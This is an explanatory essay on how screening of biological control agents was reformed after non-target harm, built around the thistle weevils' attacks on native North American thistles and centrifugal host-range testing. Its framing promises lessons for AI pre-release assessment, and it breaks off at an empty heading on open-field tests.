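# How the screening of biological control agents was reformed after non-target harm, and what its record suggests for AI assessment

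## Classical biological control and the errors a screen can make

Classical biological control is the release of a foreign natural enemy, usually an insect, so that it establishes permanently and suppresses an invasive pest or weed. The released organism is called the agent, the species it is meant to suppress is the target, and any other species it might attack is a non-target. Agents against weeds are mostly plant-feeding insects, with some mites and fungi. Agents against insect pests are mostly predators and parasitoids. A parasitoid is an insect whose young develop in or on another insect and kill it.

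According to the North American website iBiocontrol, biological control of weeds dates to the mid-1800s, when people in India released scale insects against invasive cacti, and more than 540 agents have since been released against 230 weed species in 97 countries. Kenis, Hurley and colleagues (2017) counted 6,158 introductions of predators and parasitoids against insect pests up to 2010. Some releases harmed native species, and scientists and governments responded with stricter tests, international codes and new laws. Researchers later compared the tests' predictions with what the agents did. That record may also be useful to people who assess AI models before release.

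Invasive species often thrive because they arrive without the insects and diseases that kept their numbers down at home. By the time anyone considers biological control, the species has usually spread too far to eradicate. According to a report under the Convention on Biological Diversity, chemical and mechanical control can be costly and brings only brief, local relief, so land managers have to repeat it indefinitely. Yellow starthistle, a spiny Mediterranean weed, infests about 18 million acres of the western United States. In California, managers treat about one percent of the infested area with herbicide, according to the US Invasive Species Advisory Committee (ISAC) in *Addressing the Needs of Classical Biological Control Programs* (2016). A biological control agent that spreads by itself can reach the untreated area. ISAC also cites an assessment of every Australian weed programme from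 1903 to 2005, failures included, which found a benefit of $23 for each dollar spent.

Most agents nonetheless fail to control their targets. ISAC gives predators and parasitoids of invasive insects an establishment rate of 35% and a success rate of 14.5%. Kenis and colleagues report control of 172 out of 588 target pests, or 29%. The success rates probably differ because ISAC counted introductions and Kenis and colleagues counted pests, and practitioners made about ten introductions per pest. For weeds, *Fly in the Ointment* (Lesieur, Thomann and colleagues, 2025) cites complete control in about a quarter of programmes and at least substantial control in 50 to 70%. Regulators are therefore weighing possible harm against an uncertain benefit.

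### The vedalia beetle

In 1887 cottony cushion scale, a sap-sucking insect from Australia, threatened to destroy California's young citrus industry. Hoddle recounts the response in *Biological Control of Icerya purchasi with Rodolia cardinalis in the Galapagos*. Charles Valentine Riley, the federal government's chief entomologist, picked Albert Koebele to look for the pest's enemies in Australia. To get around limits on federal travel money, Koebele went officially to attend an exposition in Melbourne. In October 1888 he found the vedalia beetle feeding on the scale in an Adelaide garden, and he shipped 129 beetles to Los Angeles in three consignments. An entomologist there put them in a tent over one infested citrus tree.

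By June 1889 growers had received 10,500 beetles from that orchard. The beetle had the scale under control within about 18 months of the project's start. Orange shipments from Los Angeles County rose from 700 to 2,000 carloads in a year. A century later, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that growers needed no pesticides against the scale.

Less than three months passed between the first consignment and the first release on another grower's trees. Nothing in Hoddle's account suggests that anyone tested the beetle on other insects first. In the Galápagos, where the scale was damaging rare native plants, researchers brought the same species into quarantine in 1999 and tested it on 16 insect species from nine families. Its larvae could not complete development on the non-target prey, and the researchers received permission to release it in 2002. Field observations and large cage studies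 in 2009 found no attacks on other insects. As far as anyone can tell, the Californians picked a safe agent in 1888, but they had little basis for knowing that.

Public discussion of biological control tends to start with two worse choices, the cane toad in Australia and the Javan mongoose in the Caribbean. Both are vertebrates with broad diets, and nobody screened them for host specificity, meaning how narrow a range of species an agent attacks. iBiocontrol says such cases "have nothing to do with the discipline of true classical biological control", which it describes as relying on rigorous testing. That definition is a little too convenient, because admitting only well-tested agents excludes many failures and might also exclude the vedalia beetle's success in California. A narrower reason to set the toad and the mongoose aside is that, without a host-specificity test, there was no prediction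 to compare with the outcome. Their releases show the danger of unscreened generalists, but not how well a screen works.

### Why a release is permanent

An established biological control agent goes on breeding and spreading, whereas a spraying programme ends when people stop spraying. *Field Release of Ceratapion basicorne* (2019), the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) environmental assessment of a weevil for use against yellow starthistle, states that if the weevil moved to other plants, the effects "may not be easily reversed". It treats release at a single site as equivalent to release over the whole area that has potential hosts and a suitable climate. iBiocontrol lists "irreversible" among the method's disadvantages and self-dispersal among its advantages, though these are largely the same property.

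Political borders offer limited protection against the spread of a released agent. *Successes We May Not Have Had* (Hinz, Schwarzländer and colleagues, 2014) describes a stem-boring weevil released in North America against Dalmatian toadflax, a rangeland weed. California at first refused the weevil because of concern for the weed's native relatives, and later allowed one release far from the plants at risk. Observers have since also found the weevil in northern California, where it most likely arrived unaided from Oregon. Nobody can reliably recall an agent, so most of the protection has to come from the tests before release.

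### What host-range tests measure

A host is a species on which an agent feeds or develops. An agent's fundamental host range is the set of species on which it can complete its development when confined with them. Its field host range, or realized host range, is the set of species it uses in the open.

Suppose that a foreign weed called greyspur has overrun a country's pastures, and that a leaf beetle eats it in its homeland. The invaded country also has a harmless native relative, dwarf spur. Researchers can put the beetle through three kinds of test:

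- **No-choice test.** Researchers confine the beetle with dwarf spur alone and record whether it feeds, lays eggs and produces a new generation. A beetle that would ignore dwarf spur in a meadow may eat it here, because the alternative is starvation.
- **Choice test.** Researchers put greyspur and dwarf spur in one cage and count the eggs and feeding marks on each. The counts show which plant the beetle prefers at close quarters, though the cage still prevents it from searching as it would outdoors.
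- **Open-field test.** Researchers set out uncaged plants of both species, usually in the beetle's homeland, and let wild or released beetles find them. The beetle can use sight and smell and can fly away, so the result comes closest to its behaviour after release.

The apparent host range usually shrinks along this sequence. *Host Range and Impact of Dichrorampha aeratana* (2021) provides an example from a moth being studied as an agent against oxeye daisy. Of 74 non-target plant species in no-choice tests, 11 supported at least partial larval development. When researchers offered the moth ten of those 11 alongside other plants, it laid eggs on five in cages and on two in the open field, both ornamentals closely related to the weed. Schaffner, Smith and Cristofaro (2018), in *A Review of Open-Field Host Range Testing*, consider open-field studies potentially important for any candidate that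 quarantine tests have not shown to live on a single host.

Hinz and colleagues knew of no agent that had attacked a plant outside its fundamental host range. A regulator who refuses everything that develops on a valued plant in a no-choice test should therefore be very safe if the tests measure that range correctly, but sometimes they do not. Earlier French tests of a fly proposed against saffron thistle in Australia suggested that the fly could not complete development on safflower, an oilseed crop, and did not lay eggs on it. Other researchers then found the fly infesting safflower in Greece. Lesieur and colleagues repeated the no-choice test with safflower at three growth stages, and the fly developed. Plants with young flower buds seemed the most susceptible. Nobody had released the fly in Australia, so the mistake only wasted time. Researchers also have to choose which plants to test,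 and the rules for that choice became much stricter from the 1970s.

Non-target attack in the field takes two forms. Spillover attack falls on relatives of the target and does not persist where the target is absent. When greyspur collapses, for instance, hungry beetles may strip the dwarf spur growing nearby and then die out. Sustained attack comes from an agent population that can live on the non-target species alone, so it continues even when the weed declines.

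Damage to non-target plants can be confined to the area around the target weed, as it was with two species of leaf beetle released against purple loosestrife, a wetland weed. Researchers in Oregon set out crepe myrtle, a popular ornamental in the same plant family, at increasing distances from a heavily infested loosestrife stand. Hinz and colleagues report that extensive defoliation stopped within 30 metres of the stand and that damage approached zero at about 50 metres. The beetles cannot develop on crepe myrtle, so they could not have sustained the attack without loosestrife.

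### Four outcomes of a screen

A screen sorts candidates into those the regulator refuses and those it approves. Each candidate is also either harmful or safe in the field, whether or not anyone finds out. That gives four outcomes, and a letter here stands for the number of candidates in each.

| | Refused | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful in the field** | Correct refusal (a) | False negative (b) |
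| **Safe in the field** | False positive (c) | Correct approval (d) |

Sensitivity is the share of harmful candidates that the regulator refuses, a/(a+b). Specificity is the share of safe candidates that the regulator approves, d/(c+d). This term is unrelated to an insect's host specificity. The base rate is the share of all candidates that would cause harm, (a+b)/(a+b+c+d). When the base rate is low, even an accurate screen can refuse more safe candidates than harmful ones, as the figures for Australia's imported plants will show.

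Whether a screen made an error depends on what counts as harm. A leaf beetle released in California in 1945 against St John's wort, a pasture weed, also attacks a native relative of the weed, but the native plant has stayed common. Approving the beetle was a false negative if any feeding on a native species counts as harm, but correct if harm means a lasting decline in a native population. People who disagree about the safety record of biological control are often using different thresholds for harm, so a count of failures means little without a stated threshold.

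### Why wrong refusals stay hidden

Field surveys can reveal b and d because those agents were released. For refused agents, a regulator knows only the total, a+c, because their safety was never tested in the field. The field record alone is therefore not enough to calculate sensitivity, which requires a, or specificity, which requires c. The record does give the share of approved agents that turned out harmful, b/(b+d), but a low share could mean either that the screen catches most dangerous candidates or that few candidates were dangerous.

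One way to look for false positives is to take old agents with good safety records and ask whether a regulator would refuse them now. Hinz and colleagues did this for five cases in the United States and concluded that regulators would probably refuse all five. The clearest case is a leaf beetle released in Florida in 2003 against tropical soda apple, a pasture weed. In cage tests it laid an average of 68 eggs on the weed and 0.2 on eggplant, and a few larvae matured on eggplant in a no-choice test. Researchers then found no beetles in 30 unsprayed eggplant fields in South America and no feeding on eggplant in an open-field test in Argentina. The beetle has since spread across Florida, where farmers grow several thousand acres of eggplant, and no one has reported damage to the crop.

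The five cases cannot show how common false positives are, because Hinz and colleagues chose agents they already considered safe and successful. They base their view of what a regulator would do today largely on USDA's earlier refusal of the starthistle weevil, which could develop on safflower in confinement but did not attack it in five open-field experiments. Two of the five agents had not been reported where the most vulnerable native plants grow, so part of their safety remains untested.

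Regulators can also reverse a refusal. California first turned down the loosestrife beetles because they fed on crepe myrtle in quarantine, but the Oregon experiment persuaded it to allow them into the north of the state. That experiment was possible only because other states had already released the beetles. USDA also eventually reversed its refusal of the starthistle weevil. UC Weed Science, a University of California blog, reports a permit for California in October 2019.

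False positives can be expensive. Landcare Research, in *St John's wort beetles more than pay off*, estimates that the beetles' control of the weed saves New Zealand's hill-country farmers $15.5 million a year, and puts the benefit at 6,254 times the upfront cost. Hinz and colleagues cite a New Zealand review's conclusion that the country would not approve the beetles under its current protocols. The beetles were an exceptional success, and most refused agents would presumably have achieved far less.

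Irreversibility is still a fair argument for leaning towards refusal. A regulator can reconsider a refused agent ten years later, after ten more years of weeds and herbicide, but a harmful agent stays once released. However, a mistaken refusal is harder to notice than a harmful release. Damage to a native plant can be traced to the agent, but when a pasture stays weedy, nothing visibly links the weeds to the decision not to release a beetle that would have cleared them. ISAC attributes part of the long delays in US approvals to government agencies' tendency to avoid risk and put off decisions.

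*Progress in risk assessment for classical biological control* (2010) acknowledges that regulators make these decisions under considerable uncertainty. Past introductions are the main way to check the decisions, so each case below covers what researchers tested before the release, what they predicted, what the agent did in the field, and which rule changed as a result.

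## The thistle weevil in North America

*Rhinocyllus conicus* is a Eurasian weevil, three to six millimetres long, whose larvae eat the developing seeds of thistles. Entomologists released it in Canada in 1968 and in the United States in 1969, mainly against musk thistle, a spiny Eurasian pasture weed. Livestock avoid musk thistle and graze the plants around it, which gives the weed an advantage, according to Bugwood Wiki's *Carduus nutans*. In spring the weevils lay eggs on young flower heads, and the larvae burrow in and feed for 25 to 40 days. An attacked plant survives but produces fewer seeds, so any control comes gradually, as fewer seedlings grow.

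Musk thistle belongs to the genus *Carduus*, but the weevil now breeds on many of the more than 90 thistles native to North America in a related genus, *Cirsium*. Biologists still disagree about whether the tests failed to reveal this danger or whether regulators knew of it and were not concerned.

### What the first tests covered

*Nontarget Effects—The Achilles’ Heel of Biological Control?* (Louda, Pemberton and colleagues, 2003) summarises the evidence from before the release. In the field in Europe, the weevil used seven of nine *Carduus* species, four of 17 *Cirsium* species, and two thistles from other genera. In no-choice tests, adults refused unrelated crops but fed on 12 of 16 European thistles. In choice tests, they preferred musk thistle leaves to those of nine of 11 other thistles. Researchers also tested whether weevils would breed when confined with two European species of *Carduus*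 and two of *Cirsium*. Their offspring completed development on all four, although the new adults from *Cirsium* were 10% smaller than their parents from musk thistle.

The only North American plant in these trials was wavyleaf thistle, a native *Cirsium*. Researchers offered its leaves to adult weevils, which accepted them inconsistently. They did not test whether larvae could develop in its flower heads. Larvae do most of the damage, so the leaf trial provided very little information about the risk. The tests had shown that some *Cirsium* species were suitable hosts, but nobody had measured how suitable the American ones were.

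The argument for release was that the weevil would do little harm to native thistles even if it used them. It preferred musk thistle, its larvae died more often on *Cirsium*, and the native species seemed too sparse to support many weevils. In a small Canadian test after the release, larval mortality was 20 times higher on a native thistle than on musk thistle, and the new adults weighed 5.8% less. The entomologists Zwölfer and Harris, who published the combined results only in 1984, conceded that it was hard to argue convincingly that native thistles would escape damage, but they thought it "unlikely that the native thistles will be adopted as a prime host".

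According to the Integrated Weed Control Project's *Rhinocyllus conicus*, a Washington State University page, the weevil was approved because people did not value native thistles at the time. Louda and colleagues report that some ranchers even considered damage to these thistles a bonus. With crops apparently safe, regulators had little reason to ask for more tests.

### Spread onto native thistles

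Reports of the weevil on native thistles began soon after the release. In Montana in the 1970s, a researcher found its eggs on 98 to 99% of musk thistles and on 22 to 41% of the wavyleaf thistles growing with them. Later surveys in California found it developing in 17 native species, three of them rare, which made up 57% of those sampled. Some weevils from native Californian thistles were larger than weevils from *Carduus*, the opposite of what the European cage tests had suggested. By 2001, the weevil had been recorded on 22 native species in North America.

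These records showed that the weevil used native thistles, but not that it made them rarer. A plant population can lose many seeds without declining if the ground has room for only a few seedlings. Measuring the effect on a population requires data from before the weevil arrived, which ecologists in Nebraska happened to have.

*Population Growth of Rhinocyllus conicus* (Louda, 1998) followed two native thistles, Platte and wavyleaf, at two nature reserves 330 kilometres apart in the Nebraska Sandhills. Each year from 1990 to 1996, the team sampled 10 to 42 Platte thistles per reserve and dissected 29 to 127 of their flower heads. Samples of wavyleaf thistle were generally smaller. At one reserve, Arapaho Prairie, researchers had been studying the insects in Platte thistle heads since 1977 and had never found the weevil.

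The first immature weevils appeared in 1993, at both reserves and in both thistles, about 20 years after the first releases in Nebraska. Numbers on Platte thistle then rose steeply until the study ended, and the weevil increased faster at Arapaho Prairie, which had no grazing, than at the grazed reserve. Neither reserve was close to dense stands of musk thistle, and the attack was sustained, unlike the spillover from the loosestrife beetles in Oregon.

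Wavyleaf thistle suffered much less than Platte thistle, and Louda thinks timing is the most likely reason. Platte thistle starts forming flower heads three to four weeks earlier, when the weevils are laying eggs, and its timing closely matches musk thistle's. Wavyleaf thistle, the only native species in the 1960s trials, was therefore a poor stand-in for the species most at risk. Even a full breeding test on it might have led researchers to underestimate the danger to Platte thistle.

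### The decline of Platte thistle

In 1996, a Platte thistle head with weevils produced about five viable seeds, compared with about 35 in a similar head without them (Rose, Louda and Rees, 2005, *Demographic and evolutionary impacts of native and invasive insect herbivores*). This 86% loss applies to infested heads, not to the whole population. Attack was patchy, and Louda's team saw adult weevils on 23% of the plants it sampled at Arapaho Prairie that year.

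Platte thistle is unusually vulnerable to seed loss because each plant flowers once and dies, it does not spread by roots or shoots, and its seeds do not persist in the soil. Earlier experiments had also found that more seed led to more seedlings. Rose and colleagues counted plants in five plots of 144 square metres each at Arapaho Prairie. Between 1991 and 2002 the total ranged from 56 to 529 plants, and it fell consistently after 1993, the year the weevil appeared.

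To estimate how much of this the weevil could explain, they built a model that predicts next year's plants from this year's:

n(y, t+1) = ∫ [p(x, y) + f(x, y)] n(x, t) dx

Here n(x, t) is the number of plants of size x in year t. The term p(x, y) covers plants that survive without flowering and grow from size x to size y, and f(x, y) covers new seedlings of size y from flowering parents of size x. The weevil enters only through seed production, which they estimated from 260 plants:

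seeds per plant = exp(0.37 + 2.02x − 0.02e − 1.96D)

In this equation, x is the logarithm of the plant's diameter at its base, e is the number of weevil eggs, and D is damage by native insects. Each extra egg thus cuts the expected seed by about 2%, and 50 eggs cut it by 63%.

The model's main output is the yearly growth rate, λ, which is above 1 when a population grows and below 1 when it shrinks. For Platte thistle, λ was 1.38 without insects and 1.05 with only native seed-eating insects. Adding the weevil pushed λ below 1 in every year after 1995, and Rose and colleagues concluded that the weevil could drive Platte thistle extinct.

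That conclusion assumes that each seed keeps the same chance of becoming a seedling. In the plots, that chance seemed to rise when seeds were scarce. When the model includes this effect, the population settles at a lower level instead of disappearing. The predicted reduction is up to 95% if plants of the same size all receive the same number of eggs, and up to 69% if the eggs are clumped, as they were in the field. Clumping helps the thistle because each additional egg on a plant does less damage. Two similar plants with 50 eggs each keep 37% of their seed, but if one has 100 eggs and the other none, together they keep 57%.

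The evidence for a large decline at Arapaho Prairie is fairly strong, but the evidence for extinction is weaker. The plots were all on one prairie, numbers had varied a lot between years even before 1993, and the link between seeds and seedlings rests on 11 yearly data points. Attack on Platte thistle also seemed to ease as the plant became scarce, while attack on wavyleaf thistle increased. However, the model holds the weevil's attack at its current level, so it would underestimate the damage if attack began increasing again.

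### A forecast for Pitcher's thistle

Pitcher's thistle, a close relative of Platte thistle, grows around the Great Lakes and is federally listed as threatened. Louda, Rand and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluation of ecological risk to populations of a threatened plant*, tried to estimate the danger from the weevil in advance. In the laboratory, the weevil's feeding and egg-laying did not differ significantly between Pitcher's thistle and musk thistle. In a garden, weevils found Pitcher's thistle unaided and completed their development on it. The researchers then compared the plant's flowering season with the weevil's expected activity at eight sites in two national parks over three years. The periods overlapped for 99% of flower heads in the southern park and 78% in the northern one.

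They put these results into a population model, assuming that the weevil would lay as many eggs on Pitcher's thistle as on Platte thistle. The predicted annual growth rate, λ, fell from 0.9897 to 0.8686, which cut the time for a population to halve (ln 0.5 / ln λ) from 66.9 years to 4.9. With the egg-laying rate from the laboratory, the predicted decline was even faster. The thistle was already declining slowly without the weevil, and the forecast depends on weevils reaching the wild plants in numbers like those in Nebraska.

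The laboratory result suggests that an ordinary preference test might have revealed the risk if researchers in the 1960s had included Pitcher's thistle in their original tests of the weevil.

### Had the weevil changed?

The weevil might have caused unexpected damage because it evolved a taste for native thistles after its release, in which case the original tests might have been accurate when researchers ran them. Arnett and Louda (2002) checked this in *Re-test of Rhinocyllus conicus host specificity, and the prediction of ecological risk*, using weevils whose ancestors had lived in North America for 28 generations.

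Researchers put a branch of musk thistle, a branch of Platte thistle and two mating pairs of weevils in each of 32 cages. Half the cages held weevils collected from musk thistle, and half held weevils from Platte thistle. The weevils laid eggs on musk thistle in 93% of cages and on Platte thistle in 68%, and they laid significantly more eggs on musk thistle. Which thistle they had come from made no difference. In a separate field experiment, larvae were heavier after six weeks on musk thistle than on Platte thistle, but the difference in adult weight was not statistically significant.

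The weevils' preference had therefore not changed noticeably, though only the general pattern can be compared because the original tests did not include Platte thistle. Larvae grew better on Platte thistle if their parents had come from it rather than from musk thistle, which hints at adaptation or perhaps an effect passed on by the mother. But the weevils still preferred musk thistle even after Platte thistle had begun to decline, so a change in preference cannot explain the damage.

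The first tests had shown the basic risk, because the weevil bred on every *Cirsium* species in the breeding test. Zwölfer and Harris incorrectly inferred the size of that risk from preference and larval growth.

### Why preference in a cage is a poor guide to damage

*Assessment of ecological risks in weed biocontrol* (2005), a review of the thistle research, says that inference assumes that damage to a plant population is proportional to how much the insect prefers the plant and how well the insect grows on it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leaf beetle from the previous section lays 90 eggs on greyspur and 10 on dwarf spur when caged with both. A regulator relying on this assumption might expect little damage to dwarf spur, but beetles that spread to a valley without greyspur would lay all their eggs on dwarf spur.

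This is roughly what happened in the Sandhills, where musk thistle does not grow alongside Platte thistle. Arnett and Louda call preference "basically irrelevant" to the outcome there. They add that successful control could make the problem worse, because native plants become the weevils' main food when the weed declines. The low density of native thistles, which had seemed reassuring before release, may also have concentrated the weevils on fewer flower heads.

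Researchers also can't tell from an agent's preference how much damage a plant population can bear. That depends on whether seeds limit the population's numbers, how many seeds native insects already take, and whether the plant flowers when the agent is laying eggs. Arnett and Louda wanted researchers to collect such data and run no-choice tests on native plants before release. This would make screening slower and more expensive, and a full population study of every native relative is hardly practical. Flowering dates are much easier to obtain, and researchers could have used them to identify Platte thistle as a plant at risk.

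The argument is weaker for an agent that can develop only on the target weed. The difficulty arises when it can also develop on native plants and a regulator relies on the agent's preference for the weed to protect them.

### A second weevil, tested on native thistles

A later case is a harder test of the screening methods because this time researchers did include native plants. *Larinus carlinae*, which older papers call *L. planus*, is a European weevil that also eats seeds in thistle heads. It reached the eastern United States by accident. Researchers had considered it as a control agent in the 1960s, but nobody officially introduced it because its diet was broader than that of *Rhinocyllus*. Once it was in North America, interest revived in using it against Canada thistle, which is a Eurasian weed despite its name.

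The entomologist McClay offered the weevil five native thistles. According to Louda and colleagues, it fed less on these, on average, than on Canada thistle, but the difference was not statistically significant. The weevil laid eggs on two of the native species, which supported some larval development, but no new adults emerged. McClay concluded in 1990 that the weevil was "unlikely to form significant populations" on native thistles and that releases in western Canada should be considered. During the 1990s, agencies distributed the weevil in British Columbia and six western US states.

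In 1999 researchers found the weevil on Tracy's thistle, an uncommon native plant in western Colorado. The weevil had destroyed 75% of the main seed-producing flower heads. Takahashi, Louda and colleagues (2009), in *Occurrence of Trichosirocalus horridus*, put the loss of viable seed at 58.1%. Nearby Canada thistle, the target weed, had lost only 5.2% of its seed, with no sign that the weevil was responsible.

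The weevil's host preference again misled researchers, and so did the no-choice test. As with the saffron thistle fly, the test understated the fundamental host range. McClay saw no adults emerge on wavyleaf thistle, but the weevil can complete its development on Tracy's thistle, a variety of that species. Larval development on two native species was already a warning, and a more cautious reader of the data could have refused the weevil on that basis.

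Dodge (2005), in *Ecological Effects of the Biocontrol Insects, Larinus planus and Rhinocyllus conicus*, looked for the same problem elsewhere. The survey covered 72 *Larinus* release sites in nine states between 2001 and 2004, with 186 populations of 14 kinds of native thistle. *Larinus* was on four of the native kinds, and on native plants at 67% of the sites where it had established on Canada thistle. *Rhinocyllus* was at 92% of the *Larinus* release sites and on all but one of the native kinds. Plants with weevils lost more than half their seed. Dodge also kept weevils off some native thistles in Colorado and found strong evidence that seed loss was reducing the number of new plants.

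*Larinus* had also escaped some of the usual oversight, a problem that better host tests would not have fixed. Because it had arrived by accident, people could redistribute it without the federal permit that a deliberately introduced agent needed. The main scientific advisory group for weed agents apparently never formally evaluated its release.

### The defence, and the end of US approval

Hoddle (2004), in *The Strength of Biological Control in the Battle against Invasive Pests*, attributes the problems with both weevils to laws that let people move them around and to a change in social values, rather than to a flaw in host-range testing. Both weevils were known to breed on a variety of thistles, so attacks on native species were to be expected. People in the 1960s accepted damage to native plants that they no longer accepted in 2003.

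Hoddle is right that the attacks fell within the known host range. Approving *Rhinocyllus* was arguably correct by the standards of the 1960s, when the main concern was crops, but it was a false negative if harm means a lasting decline in a native plant population. Hoddle's defence also does not account for the size of the damage. Zwölfer and Harris argued in 1984 that the effect on native thistles would be small, rather than simply dismissing the plants as worthless. Values may already have been shifting by then, but their prediction was wrong.

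Dense weevil populations can cut musk thistle's seed production by more than 50%, according to Pestinfo-Wiki's *Rhinocyllus conicus (weed bioagent)*, and thistle numbers then fall over several years. Successful control often lets pasture grasses such as fescue recover, though sometimes another weed, spotted knapweed, takes over instead. In southern California, however, the weevil did little against Italian thistle, probably because it laid its eggs at the wrong time. These findings do not measure the value of the saved pasture, so they cannot show whether it outweighed the loss of native thistles.

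The US withdrew its approval of the weevil in stages. Louda's group reported the damage to native thistles in *Science* in 1997. Dodge writes that the USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), which regulates such releases, has since denied new permits to move *Rhinocyllus* between states. In August 2000 APHIS removed it from the list of insects preapproved for interstate movement. The Integrated Weed Control Project says the agency revoked all existing interstate permits that year, and links the change to the new value people placed on native species. By then the rules on testing native relatives had also tightened, and in 1998 Louda had doubted that the weevil would still qualify for release.

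The withdrawal came 31 years after the first US release and more than 20 years after the Montana reports of eggs on wavyleaf thistle. It could stop people from carrying the weevil to new states, but the weevil had already spread to at least 26 states. iBiocontrol's *musk thistle head weevil Rhinocyllus conicus* lists the species as not approved in the United States but still approved in Canada.

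## How host-range testing was tightened

The entomologists who judged the thistle weevil mainly by its behaviour on European plants were following normal practice for the 1960s. Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer (2019), in *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?*, divide the history of testing weed agents into three periods, according to which plants researchers chose to test:

- Until 1960, researchers either did no host testing or checked only that an agent would leave crops alone.
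- From 1961 to 1990, they tested more relatives of the weed, to find out what the agent could actually live on. They usually took these plants from the weed's home region.
- From about 1990, they increasingly tested plants native to the country where they planned to release the agent.

Testing an insect on crops gives very little information about whether it will eat other plants. A beetle that refuses wheat, cotton and apple leaves is probably safe for those crops, but it may still eat a wild relative of the weed. By testing the weed's relatives, researchers can find how closely related a plant must be for the beetle to eat it, and make an informed guess about plants they have not tested. According to iBiocontrol's *Classical weed biocontrol*, the United States required crop tests from the 1940s under the Plant Quarantine Act of 1912. The aim of testing shifted towards estimating the whole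 host range after the Endangered Species Act of 1973 extended protection to native plants.

### Wapshere's centrifugal method

Most test lists since the 1970s follow a method that A. J. Wapshere, an entomologist at the Australian research agency CSIRO, published in 1974. Wapshere called it centrifugal phylogenetic testing. Researchers start with the weed's closest relatives and work outward:

1. other forms of the weed's own species
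2. other species in the same genus
3. other genera in the same tribe, which is a group of closely related genera
4. the rest of the subfamily
5. the rest of the family
6. other families in the same order

Suppose the leaf beetle proposed against greyspur breeds on two other species in greyspur's genus, but on nothing from the other genera in the tribe or subfamily. The researchers would conclude that its host range probably ends at the genus, and they could skip most of the thousands of more distantly related plants. iBiocontrol's glossary entry *centrifugal phylogenetic approach* describes the list of test plants as expanding "until specificity is established".

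Wapshere also wanted researchers to test some plants as a safeguard, even if they were unrelated to the weed. These included crops whose insects nobody had studied much, crops that had never grown within the agent's range, and plants that the agent's close relatives were known to attack.

The method relies on the fact that insects with narrow diets recognise their hosts by chemistry and structure, which related plants tend to share. *Phylogenetics informs host range testing for Acacia auriculiformis in Florida* notes that most such insects have kept the same plant associations for millions of years. There are exceptions, because unrelated plants sometimes evolve similar chemistry. The study cites one approved agent whose egg-laying depended more on how similar the plants' scents were than on how closely they were related. For another agent, a thrips tested against Brazilian peppertree, relatedness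 was a good predictor.

Wapshere's sequence did not specify which country's plants to test, so researchers could complete all six steps using only European plants. European and American thistles of the same genus belong in the same step, but they may flower at different times, and flowering time seems to have exposed Platte thistle to the weevil. Testing American native plants was therefore a separate reform, and it took longer to become common.

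### Briese's revision, and a list for earleaf acacia

A plant's genus, tribe and subfamily can be a poor guide to its evolutionary distance from other plants. Two genera in one subfamily may have separated recently or very long ago, and some traditional groups do not match the plants' real ancestry. Briese (2005) argued in *Translating host-specificity test results into the real world* that researchers should modernise Wapshere's method using current knowledge of plant family trees, much of it from DNA. Cullen, Palmer and Sheppard (2023) wrote in *Biological control of weeds in Australia* that Briese's approach would also remove many of the unrelated safeguard plants from the test lists.

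One example is earleaf acacia, a legume tree from Australia and nearby islands that has invaded southern Florida, including parts of the Everglades. To build a test list, researchers compared one gene in 126 legumes, sequencing 98 themselves and taking the other 28 sequences from a public database. They then measured each plant's distance from earleaf acacia along the branches of the resulting family tree. A distance of 0.014 means about 1.4 changes per 100 DNA letters.

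| Plant | Distance | Status | Why test it or leave it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida Keys blackbead | 0.0141 | Threatened in Florida | Test: very close relative |
| Prairie acacia | 0.0142 | Endangered in Florida | Test: very close relative |
| Catclaw blackbead | 0.0242 | Florida native | Test: close relative |
| Illinois bundleflower | 0.0328 | Native | Test: fairly close relative |
| *Poitea florida* | 0.0562 | Native to Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands | Leave out: agents are unlikely to reach it |
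| Nine commercial legumes | 0.066 or more | Economically valuable | Test: unlikely hosts, but costly if attacked |

The full primary list has 33 species. Another 30, of which 21 are threatened or endangered, are in reserve in case regulators ask for more. The Americas have no native *Acacia* in the strict sense, so the second step of Wapshere's sequence contains no Florida natives. An insect that can live only on *Acacia* should therefore be fairly safe to release there.

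The tree also confirmed Briese's objection to traditional ranks. Earleaf acacia belongs to the mimosa subfamily, but some plants from a neighbouring subfamily turned out to be more closely related to it than some mimosas. Researchers following the old ranks would have tested those plants too late, or perhaps not at all.

Using DNA changed the list only moderately, though. In 2019, a federal advisory group had broadly accepted an older list based on Wapshere's method. That list included nine of the 15 mimosas on the new one, seven of the nine plants from the neighbouring subfamily, and all nine commercial species. The most useful additions were five Florida natives, which the older list had probably omitted because they were not threatened. DNA can also introduce mistakes. A wild bean appeared in the wrong part of the evolutionary tree, and the researchers recommended collecting and sequencing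 a new sample.

### What cage tests can get wrong

Researchers generally run no-choice tests on the widest range of plants. They then run choice tests on the plants the agent accepted, along with any plants of special concern.

A no-choice test skips the insect's normal search for a host, so it can exaggerate the danger to a plant. A badly run test can also make the more dangerous mistake of understating it, as when French researchers wrongly concluded that the saffron thistle fly does not develop on safflower. Van Klinken and Edwards (2002), in *Is host-specificity of weed biological control agents likely to evolve rapidly*, recommend using healthy insects, usually ones with no experience of other hosts, and running the test for the insect's whole life. Some insects accept a poor host only after a long time without a better one, and a short test would miss this.

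Even a perfect no-choice test measures only the insects as they are before release, and their descendants might evolve. Van Klinken and Edwards found no evidence that any weed agent had gained a new host this way, but in one case an agent may have become better at using a plant it could already live on. Larvae of a St John's wort beetle in California seemed to survive better on a related ornamental if their parents came from that plant. The experiment used only 30 larvae, and van Klinken and Edwards wanted it repeated more rigorously.

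A choice test can miss an insect's second-best host, which matters once the weed becomes scarce, as happened with the thistle weevil. Researchers in China measured this effect in a leaf beetle that attacks common ragweed, with sunflower as the non-target plant. The beetle laid no eggs on sunflower when the two plants grew in alternating rings. When sunflower surrounded a central square of ragweed, 0.1% of the eggs were on sunflower. In a third layout, the researchers removed the ragweed partway through, and the share rose to 3%, which is still low but would have been missed in a test that used only alternating rings.

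Briese helped develop this last design, the two-phase test. Researchers let insects settle on a plot of target and non-target plants, then remove the target plants. Briese and colleagues tried it outdoors with four insect species proposed for controlling blue heliotrope, a South American plant that became a weed in Australia. Once the heliotrope was gone, two of the species left quickly. A third stayed for several days and nibbled a non-target plant before disappearing, and the fourth colonised a non-target plant and fed on it.

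### What open-field tests can get wrong

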